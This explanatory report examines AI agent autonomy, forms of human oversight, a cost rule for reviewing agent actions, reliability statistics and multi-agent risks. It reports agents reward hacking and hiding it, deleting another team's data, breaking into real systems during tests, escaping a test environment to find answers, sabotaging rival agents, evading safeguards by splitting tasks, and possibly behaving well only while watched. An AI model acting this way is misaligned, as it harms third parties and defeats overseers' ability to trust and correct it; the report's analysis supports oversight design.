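# When AI agents can act without supervision, and the case for human oversight where agents interact

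## Agents, autonomy and the forms of human oversight

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. It plans a step, acts on some outside system, observes the result and continues towards a goal. Agents write and repair software, answer customers, arrange travel and buy things. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Human oversight is the supervision of such a system by people, usually people with the authority to change what it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject back through decades of research on aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Agents complicate oversight because much of their value comes from not having to be watched, and because some of them now deal with other agents instead of people.

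### The loop and its parts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates the loop with an expenses claim. A user hands over the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the steps (read each photo, extract the amount and vendor, choose a category, file the claim) and carries them out. Then the expenses system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. A fixed script would stop or file the same claim again. The agent can identify that it doesn't have the limit, ask permission to fetch the expenses policy from the shared drive, update its plan with what it finds and continue.

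An AI agent has four parts that let it act. The model plans. The harness, which consists of the software and instructions around the model, turns the model's output into actions and can force it to stop and ask. The tools connect the model to email, calendars or an expenses system; without them, it can read a receipt but cannot file it. The environment determines which files and networks the agent can reach. A principal can set limits at any of the four.

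Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use the loop to decide whether something is an agent. Chess engines and self-driving cars also pass this test, but only within one narrow job. Reid and colleagues use words such as "plans" and "negotiates" to describe an agent's pattern of behaviour and its effects, not to imply human understanding or intent.

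### Agents that affect one another

A multi-agent setting is one in which two or more agents can affect what the others know or do. They may do this through messages in ordinary English, structured requests from one program to another, or a marketplace where one agent's offer changes the choices open to the rest. Agents that edit the same calendar can also affect each other, even if they never exchange messages.

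Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found few that deliberately connected agents across departments. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent often splits a job among several others working in parallel. But a firm can also end up in a multi-agent setting without choosing to. This has started to happen where firms build agents to serve human customers and a customer sends an agent instead. How much control a firm has depends on where the agents interact. It can set the rules for every agent within its own organisation, but it needs a contract or a platform's terms to govern interactions with another organisation's agents. On the open web, the other agent may not be bound by any rules.

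Whether the principals' interests align also matters. Suppose a company needs a caterer for a staff conference. If one of its agents gathers the requirements and another makes the booking, the setting is collaborative, because both agents work for the same principal towards the same result. If its agent and another company's agent bid for the only caterer free that day, the setting is competitive, because only one can win. If its agent bargains with the caterer's agent, the setting is mixed. Both principals gain from a deal, but the company wants a lower price and the caterer wants a higher one.

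Most real interactions between agents mix shared and competing interests, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Some of these look collaborative from outside. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents within one organisation that depend on each other's work but compete for limited resources, so an agent can improve its own metrics at the organisation's expense or do less than its share.

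### Three meanings of autonomy

People call an agent autonomous when it can finish a long task by itself, when it has permission to act without asking, or when nobody is watching it. An agent can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let an agent that can only do arithmetic run all day in the background. Permission is also separate from attention, since a user may switch off every approval prompt and still read each line as it appears, or keep the prompts and click through them unread.

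Unsupervised deployment means real use in which no person reviews an agent's actions before they take effect or watches them as they happen, although someone may well read the logs later. Full autonomy goes further, in that the agent acts across open-ended tasks and no person is expected to approve, watch or correct it. Some researchers hold that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the three can differ. On ability, it cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Yet in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic admits that the comparison is loose, since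 METR's figure measures how long the task would take a person and the Claude Code figures measure how long the agent ran. Models have also become much more capable since. Still, Anthropic concludes that people were granting agents less latitude than the models could handle.

The same data suggest that users who stop approving each action may still be watching the agent. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, though an interruption shows only that someone was watching at that moment.

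Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made by its customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The share with human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. These figures are best treated as estimates, because a Claude model classified each call individually, often without information about what happened before or after it, and all the calls came from one provider.

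### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the role they leave to the user. Its own example is a research report, but the caterer example works just as well and also involves money. Suppose the company's events manager has the same agent, with the same model and tools, in each role.

As an operator, she runs the job. She decides which caterers to look at and writes to them herself. The agent suggests search terms, summarises menus and drafts an email if she wants one, but it sends nothing.

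As a collaborator, she shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan and she edits it, then the agent collects quotes while she calls the two firms she already knows. They exchange messages often, and she can take over any part of the agent's work.

As a consultant, she supplies preferences and the agent does nearly everything else. It asks how much she cares about price compared with the vegetarian menu. When she tells it to drop one firm, it redoes the shortlist. She can pause it and request changes, but she may not be able to take over the task herself.

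As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. It has already compared the quotes and picked a firm, and now it needs a password or her confirmation of the deposit. Unlike a consultant, who is asked an open question about what she wants, an approver is given a finished choice to accept or reject.

When a person is an observer, the agent doesn't ask her anything. It chooses, signs and pays, works around whatever blocks it, and leaves an activity log. Her only control is an emergency switch that stops everything.

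A user may have several of these roles with the same agent at once. Anthropic, for example, lets users set permissions for each action, so a user can let Claude read a calendar at any time but require it to ask before sending an invitation. The "user" in this scheme does not have to be human. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is that agent's user and can act as its approver without any person approving anything.

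### Before, during and after the act

Human oversight can come before an agent's action, while it happens or afterwards. With a human in the loop, specified actions take effect only after a person approves them. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. The two arrangements lead to different outcomes when the person does nothing. For example, if an agent tries to make a booking, it doesn't go through when it needs her approval, but it does when she only has ten minutes to veto it.

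Requiring approval can prevent any action it covers, provided the approver is shown enough to see what is wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a small error in its execution, and an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Approval also cannot prevent what the agent does before asking for it. If the events manager must confirm the deposit, she can stop a bad contract, but by then the agent may have sent a dozen caterers a list of her colleagues' medical diets. Requiring approval for more actions would help, until there are so many prompts that people stop reading them.

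A person watching an agent can catch problems for which nobody thought to build an approval gate. For example, she could stop an agent that starts offering a caterer next year's business in return for a discount. But she has to notice in time, and a payment goes through in a second. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, which is over before any human could react. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a person watching a great many actions also needs some signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

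Review after an action cannot recover a non-refundable deposit, but it lets people change the agent's instructions or permissions for next time. It can also reveal patterns that no single action shows, such as an agent hiring the first firm to reply for ten events in a row. Review comes "after" an action only if the action has already taken effect. If every booking waits in a queue until Friday, a review on Friday can still prevent a bad one.

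For agents, these forms of oversight may require too much work or catch too little. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approves each item, she is back to doing the work herself. If she looks only at overall patterns, she'll miss the confidential draft that the agent sent to a journalist. They propose that the principal also set rules and values in advance, specify when the agent must hand a decision back, and revise these limits based on what she finds in the logs. The events manager might set a price ceiling, forbid the agent to share personal data and require it to check with her before it accepts any non-refundable term. This approach supplements the other forms of oversight. It can fail if the principal writes the wrong rules, if the system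 translates them badly or doesn't comply with them, or if she inspects the results carelessly.

### What makes oversight effective

Any of these arrangements can be oversight in name only. According to Baum and Laux, a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they warn of designs that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

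Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that the overseer has to meet.

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition, and so does an office where everyone ignores her objections.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
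- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter whose job is to find the best candidates, and who must also check the hiring software for unfairness, may find the two aims in conflict.

All four are matters of degree, and how much of each is needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button within reach. For software that ranks university applicants, the overseer may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault.

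These conditions mostly describe a person. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) lists four things the software around the agent must provide: a boundary on the agent's authority, a checkpoint placed according to risk, an independent basis for judgement, and a stopping effect. The two lists overlap, since an overseer has no causal power without a stopping effect. Her epistemic access is also thin without an independent basis for judgement, because all she has is the agent's own summary of its work. A second call to the same model does not automatically count as independent. Timing matters as much, since a request for confirmation is useless after the payment. For a travel booking, Shi and DiFranzo would have the checkpoint show the exact itinerary, the final price, the travellers affected and any restrictions before purchase, because asking only "Shall I proceed?" gives the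 customer too little information.

They also follow a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace (the record of what happened), checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation (a way for an affected person to challenge the result). To see how much of this the public record reveals, they coded 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts about agents. The tools through which agents act were clearly visible in 40 and traces in 37, but checkpoint placement was clear in only 6, the independence of the checker in 4, recovery in 2 and contestation in 1. The count suggests that an outsider can usually find out what an agent is able to do, but much less often who could have stopped it or how a mistake would be corrected. It cannot show that deployed agents lack these controls, because one person did most of the coding, the sample was hand-picked, and many more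 documents mentioned such controls vaguely (40 did so for checkpoints).

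## When an agent can be left to act alone

The events manager would not want to approve every web search her agent makes, but she would not want it to sign a five-year contract without her approval either. For the cases in between, researchers and regulators mostly propose the same conditions. An agent may act unsupervised when little is at stake, when people can undo the action and check its result, when the agent has a measured record of reliability on similar work, and when something can stop it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites a Singapore government framework that calls for human approval when a decision has high stakes, when an action is irreversible, when the agent behaves unusually, and wherever the user has set a boundary.

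### Low stakes

The stakes depend on what an agent can access as well as on what its principal asks it to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that software teams reuse to save time. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The task sounded harmless, and the damage was possible only because the agent could delete another team's files. Restricting an agent's access is therefore a better way to keep stakes low than judging whether its task sounds harmless.

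Even a real spending limit covers only some of what can go wrong. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small vending machine in its office. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that the agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money over the month. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. The losses were trivial, but a spending limit would not have prevented the other behavior. Still, the condition arguably worked as intended, since a vending machine is a good place to discover that an agent behaves like this.

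Small losses can also add up. An agent that wastes $2 on each booking is a nuisance to one office, but it would cost a travel company $2 million over a million bookings.

### Actions that people can undo

Reversibility is how completely and easily someone can undo an action's effects. A single job often mixes reversible and irreversible steps. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a team can restore an earlier version of its code while a message the agent sent about the change remains public. They would therefore focus human attention before steps that are hard to reverse or that affect people other than the user.

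Some actions can also be reversed only for a limited time. If a caterer allows free cancellation until Friday, a bad booking can be undone only if someone checks it by then.

Bengio and colleagues describe a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse them as a unit. This should work well inside systems the principal controls. It works less well when the actions involve outside parties. For example, a caterer whose booking is cancelled may want compensation if they have already turned away another customer for that date.

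Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives some idea of how often agents' mistakes are permanent. The project gathered 3,607 public complaints from users about misbehaving agents, and an AI classifier rated the harm in each. About 79% involved no real damage or a recoverable loss, while 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the complaints, and people choose which incidents to post about, so these percentages are not failure rates. But they suggest that an average over many minor mistakes can hide a few very harmful ones.

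### Results that people can check

Some results can be checked automatically, such as whether a program passes its tests or a set of accounts balances. Developers can train models against these checks, which is much of the reason that agents have become so good at coding and mathematics. Their performance on other work has lagged behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

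How well an agent appears to perform also depends on how its work is scored. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. An events manager who checks only that a booking exists, is within budget and has the right date could miss that the caterer has terrible reviews.

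An agent can also satisfy the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, measures how often this happens on ordinary tasks. It runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's pages and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

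| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly eighty times as often as the best, so the choice of model may matter more than many of the controls around it. But even the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, would cheat about eight times a day at a firm that gave it 1,000 tasks a day, if those tasks resembled Gray Swan's.

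*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. These results are compatible with the previous finding, since the institute tested earlier models on different work, and a model that cheats in one run out of a hundred still cheats. But a buyer who saw only one of the two findings would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

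Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. That seems right, but good behaviour on minor tasks is much weaker evidence of good behaviour on serious ones, where the agent may have different powers and face different obstacles. A cheating rate measured on one agent also may not hold in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

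### A way to stop

Bengio and colleagues call an agent interruptible if its operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse it at any point, and if the agent cannot tamper with the controls. To prevent tampering, the controls must sit outside the agent's own reasoning, for example in the infrastructure that runs it, because an agent that is only instructed to stop when told may misread or ignore that instruction. Bengio and colleagues also recommend a graduated response, in which operators could first slow the agent down, then pause it, then cut it off from sensitive systems, and end its process only if nothing else works.

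This condition is harder to meet when an agent runs unsupervised, because nobody is there to stop it, so the stop has to be automatic. A spending cap, a limit on messages per hour or a password that expires at midnight will halt an agent while its principal is asleep, but each prevents only the kind of problem that somebody anticipated.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do harm. If the agent cancels one caterer to book a cheaper one, and the spending cap stops it between the two steps, the conference has no lunch. Stopping safely therefore requires either a way to undo the unfinished work or a rule that the agent books the new caterer before it cancels the old one.

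### When a review is worth its cost

Most actions only partly meet these conditions, so the manager needs a way to trade them off. A simple rule is to compare the resources needed to check an action with the loss that checking would prevent.

Let *p* be the probability that an action contains an error, *L* the loss if the error goes through, *q* the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss is *pL*. With review, the reviewer misses a share 1 − *q* of the errors, so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, plus the review cost *c*. Review is the cheaper option when

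*p*(1 − *q*)*L* + *c* < *pL*, which simplifies to *pqL* > *c*.

Suppose the agent gets 1% of bookings wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, and each review costs $2 of someone's time. If a bad booking costs $500, a review prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.7 × $500 = $3.50 in losses, so it is worth its cost. If a bad booking costs $100, a review prevents an average of only $0.70 in losses, and the manager would do better to let the agent book alone. The break-even point is a loss of about $286 per bad booking.

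The 70% is an assumption, and how well people catch agents' errors in practice is a large, separate question. Reviewers also reject some good actions, so *c* should include the losses from those mistakes and from any delay.

A review might not be worth its cost because the agent is reliable, or because the reviewer is useless. If the reviewer catches no errors (*q* = 0), the manager following the rule would skip review however bad the agent is. So she also has to decide whether to use the agent at all. In the $500 case, the expected loss is $5 for an unreviewed booking and $3.50 for a reviewed one ($1.50 from missed errors plus $2 for the review). If the agent saves her only $3 of work per booking, she loses money either way and should make the booking herself.

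*L* also has to be the average loss, which can be far higher than the typical one. Suppose 97 out of every 100 errors cost $100 and the other three cost $100,000. The average loss is then $3,097, so a $2 review prevents about $21.70 in losses. A principal who used the typical loss of $100 instead would be inclined to leave the agent alone. If she estimates *L* from the mistakes she has seen so far, she will probably underestimate it, because she may not have seen a $100,000 error yet.

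The rule doesn't work when losses have no clear limit. Any positive *p* multiplied by an unlimited *L* is unlimited, so the formula would justify any amount of review for an action with even a remote chance of disaster. Averages are also a poor guide for a company that the first large loss would bankrupt, and some losses, such as a leak of employees' medical details, have no obvious price. In these cases, it is more useful for the principal to cap the loss by limiting the agent's access, or to leave the action to people, than to apply the formula.

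### Why a long time horizon is not reliability

The rule also needs a value for *p*, which the best-known measure of agents' abilities, METR's time horizon, doesn't supply. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon of public models in November 2026 at 27 hours, on hard tasks with checkable answers. That horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

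The 27 hours is the horizon at 50% success, so it does not mean that a principal can leave such an agent alone for three working days. On tasks of that length, the agent fails as often as it succeeds. With *p* at 50% and the same reviewer as before, review is worth its cost whenever a failure would cost more than about $6.

Companies that let agents act alone usually care about much higher success rates. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate them, which assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task (again in human time). Success then decays like a radioactive substance. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5 to the power *t*/*h*. Solving for the length at which success is 99% gives

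*t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.99) = 27 hours × 0.0145 ≈ 23 minutes.

An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person 23 minutes or less. Under the model, it would complete 80% of 8.7-hour tasks, 90% of 4.1-hour tasks, and 99.9% of tasks that take a little over two minutes.

These numbers illustrate how sharply task length must fall as the required reliability rises, but the 23-minute figure is not a sound basis for planning because it assumes a constant failure rate. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better on long tasks than the model predicts, and one that builds on an early misunderstanding may do worse. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken test questions could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high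 reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at 50% and 80%.

There is also some evidence against Ord's model for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Cutting a task from 30 minutes to two should make failure about fifteen times rarer under Ord's model, but would make little difference under Fithian's curve. If Fithian is right, a principal cannot gain much reliability by splitting half-hour tasks into shorter ones, and the true 99% horizon could easily be much shorter or longer than 23 minutes.

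The 27-hour estimate is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that METR's doubling time holds up well, but that plausible systematic errors in measuring how long the tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size here would put the 50% horizon between 12 and 62 hours and the 99% horizon between 10 and 54 minutes.

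Everyday work may also be harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he finds the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that gap may come from Naam's method, which converts scores on a different index into METR's units, but it is hard to attribute a gap this large to the conversion alone.

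### How much a clean record proves

A principal can instead measure *p* on her own work. Suppose the agent has made *n* bookings without an error. If each booking were an independent trial with error rate *p*, the chance of this record would be (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The largest *p* still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, this *p* is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

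If an agent completes 300 trials without an error, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. Thirty error-free trials, which might feel like a solid record after a month of use, leave room for an error rate of nearly 10%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand, with the same confidence, takes 3,000 error-free trials.

Her reviewers don't see every error, so their records measure *pq*, the rate of errors they catch. After *n* clean reviews, the bound lets her take *pq* to be below 3/*n*. By the review rule, the next booking is no longer worth reviewing once 3*L*/*n* is less than *c*, which means *n* has to exceed 3*L*/*c*. With $2 reviews, she needs 150 clean reviews for bookings where an error costs $100, 750 where it costs $500, and 1.5 million where it costs $1 million. This is cautious, since she might start with some trust in a model that has performed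 well elsewhere. But it shows why a clean record can justify letting an agent make small purchases, but can almost never, by itself, justify letting it take enormous risks.

All of this holds only if future use resembles the trials. Three hundred bookings with the same caterer are closer to one trial than to 300, and a new model or a new set of tools should restart the count. Anthropic's vending machine shows that a good record in one setting may not carry over to another. The company repeated the experiment with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then ran at the *Wall Street Journal*, where, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The customers there were different, and some talked the agent into bad deals.

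### When a test turns out to be real

An agent can affect real systems even during testing, which is supposed to let it fail without hurting anyone. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a configuration mistake.

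These tests appeared to meet nearly every condition for unsupervised action, but that depended on the environment being closed. The targets were imaginary, so the stakes seemed low. The testers could reset the environment afterwards, and they were running the tests to measure what the models would do. When the environment wasn't closed, the tests were no longer low-stakes or reversible. A principal who treats these conditions as separate safeguards can be badly wrong if they all depend on one unchecked belief.

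The models' own behaviour is harder to judge, because they had been told that nothing was real and any agent would find it hard to establish otherwise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

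Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations in a separate evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. The models also showed signs of deception in that evaluation, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. This was a case of reward hacking as well as a failure of containment.

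Before a test begins, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, and a system the agent can't alter should block the connection. Telling the agent that it is in a simulation doesn't contain it, and may well make it less careful.

### Autonomy earned by record

If tests are imperfect and real use is the best evidence, one option is to supervise agents closely at first and relax that supervision as they prove reliable. This is Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents. Bengio and colleagues want people to make decisions at set points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Once an agent has proved reliable, its principal can relax the approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The events manager might approve every booking at first, let the agent make $100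 bookings alone after 150 clean reviews, and let it make $500 bookings alone after 750.

Basing an agent's autonomy on its record has advantages over a fixed level of autonomy. The evidence of reliability comes from the work the agent will actually do, and the agent gets more freedom only on tasks where it has done well. Developers also have a reason to care about reliability and not only capability.

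The main objection is that people check an agent less carefully once it has a good record, which makes the record less reliable. Bengio and colleagues themselves cite warnings from Perplexity and Anthropic that users who see many approval prompts start to accept them without scrutiny. They also cite a finding in Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users an incentive to do less of it.

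An agent can be given more autonomy without becoming more reliable if its record counts only the errors a reviewer catches. Suppose an agent gets 1% of bookings wrong and an attentive reviewer catches 70% of the errors, or seven per thousand bookings. After months of good results, the reviewer gets bored and catches only 20%, or two per thousand. The agent still makes ten errors per thousand bookings, but its recorded errors have fallen by more than two-thirds, so the manager gives it more freedom.

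Anthropic's finding that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt more often, even though they approve fewer actions individually, suggests that attention doesn't always decline. But a principal who relies on a record shouldn't count on this. She could measure *q* directly by planting a few known errors among the bookings and counting how many the reviewers find. She could also keep reviewing a random sample after she stops reviewing everything. For a company with 1,000 bookings a week, reviewing 5% at $2 each costs $100 a week and yields 750 reviews in 15 weeks, enough to renew the evidence at the $500 level a few times a year.

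Some agents might still defeat the scheme. Bengio and colleagues note that agents which modify themselves through experience keep changing, so last month's record may no longer describe the current system. They also set aside the case of an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it but pursues the wrong goals. If such an agent could recognise when its principal was still deciding whether to trust it, it could behave well until she stopped checking, and even a very long clean record would be no evidence of how it would behave afterwards. Even if unlikely, this possibility is a reason to keep approval gates on irreversible actions that could cause very large losses, however good the agent's record.

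## Agents that work together: why safe parts can make an unsafe group

Suppose the events manager replaces her agent with a team of four. One collects dietary requirements, one finds caterers, one negotiates and one pays. Each agent has a good record on its own part of the job. A common argument for human oversight holds that she still shouldn't leave the team alone:

1. Developers mostly test agents one at a time.
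2. Interaction between agents produces harms that these tests miss.
3. People can notice and stop some of these harms when automatic checks do not.
4. The harm that people prevent in this way exceeds the cost of supervision.
5. Therefore, people should supervise agents where they interact.

Premises 3 and 4 depend on how well people supervise and how much their time costs. Premises 1 and 2 come first because if people can predict how a team will behave by testing each agent alone, the team needs no more supervision than its members do.

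In 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* stated premise 1 without qualification, saying that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although these systems will soon interact. That is less true now. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), for example, describes experiments on groups of up to 80 agents. But no developer can test every combination. Twenty kinds of agent require 20 tests if each works alone, 190 in pairs and 1,140 in threes. A caterer's agent might also run on a model that didn't exist when the manager's supplier ran its tests. So premise 1 will probably stay roughly true, even for developers who take the problem seriously.

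### What gets lost between agents

The simplest way for a team to do worse than its members is to lose information at handoffs. If each handoff preserves 98% of a brief, ten handoffs preserve about 82% (0.98^10). If the brief listed 50 dietary requirements for a conference, about nine would be lost, even though each agent would score 98% when tested alone. The calculation assumes that each agent loses a random 2% and that no later agent recovers it.

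*Multi-Agent Risks* includes a small experiment on this. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. Its score fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% per step. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and asking for a funny version invites it to drop facts, so an ordinary handoff between current agents should lose much less. Still, small losses would compound in the same way. The manager can avoid most of this by giving every agent the original list of diets instead of the previous agent's summary.

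A group can also lose information that nobody has distorted. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which property to buy. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that should have led the group to the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of episodes. Groups running the other models chose it in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. This is better evidence for premise 2 than the rewriting experiment, because the groups failed at a problem the models could solve. Anthropic points out that human committees have the same weakness.

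### Cascades and diffused responsibility

In a cascade, one agent's action causes a problem for the next agent, whose response makes things worse for others. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. Checking the queue more often is a sensible way for one agent to get its job through. When many agents did this, some of them 30 times a second, they flooded the system. In one run, the system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million job requests they sent.

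Conflicts can escalate in a similar way. In another experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of the same model, working on the same machine, to translate a program into three different programming languages, without telling them about one another. Each soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. None of the three instructions was harmful by itself. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

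In many of the runs that ended well, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to intervene. That gives premise 3 some support. Someone had given three incompatible instructions, and a person could have resolved this underlying problem in a sentence by picking a language.

Responsibility can also diffuse, so that each agent does less because it expects another to do the job. Suppose an agent working alone catches 90% of the errors in a set of contracts. If two agents share the job and each checks less carefully, each might catch only 60%. Together they would catch 84%, which is worse than one careful checker. These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence that AI agents behave this way.

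A related problem, in which no agent has both the information and the power to prevent a harm, has better examples. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that split a cyber campaign among several agents to get past their safeguards. An agent that reliably refuses harmful work may still help if its own piece looks innocent. Agents in a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues had the opposite problem. They recognised a cheat and reported it to their group, but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading.

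### How cheating spreads

The most detailed evidence for premise 2 comes from Vaid, who found that agents copy a teammate's cheat, based on 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the test or write code for specific test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted or rejected it.

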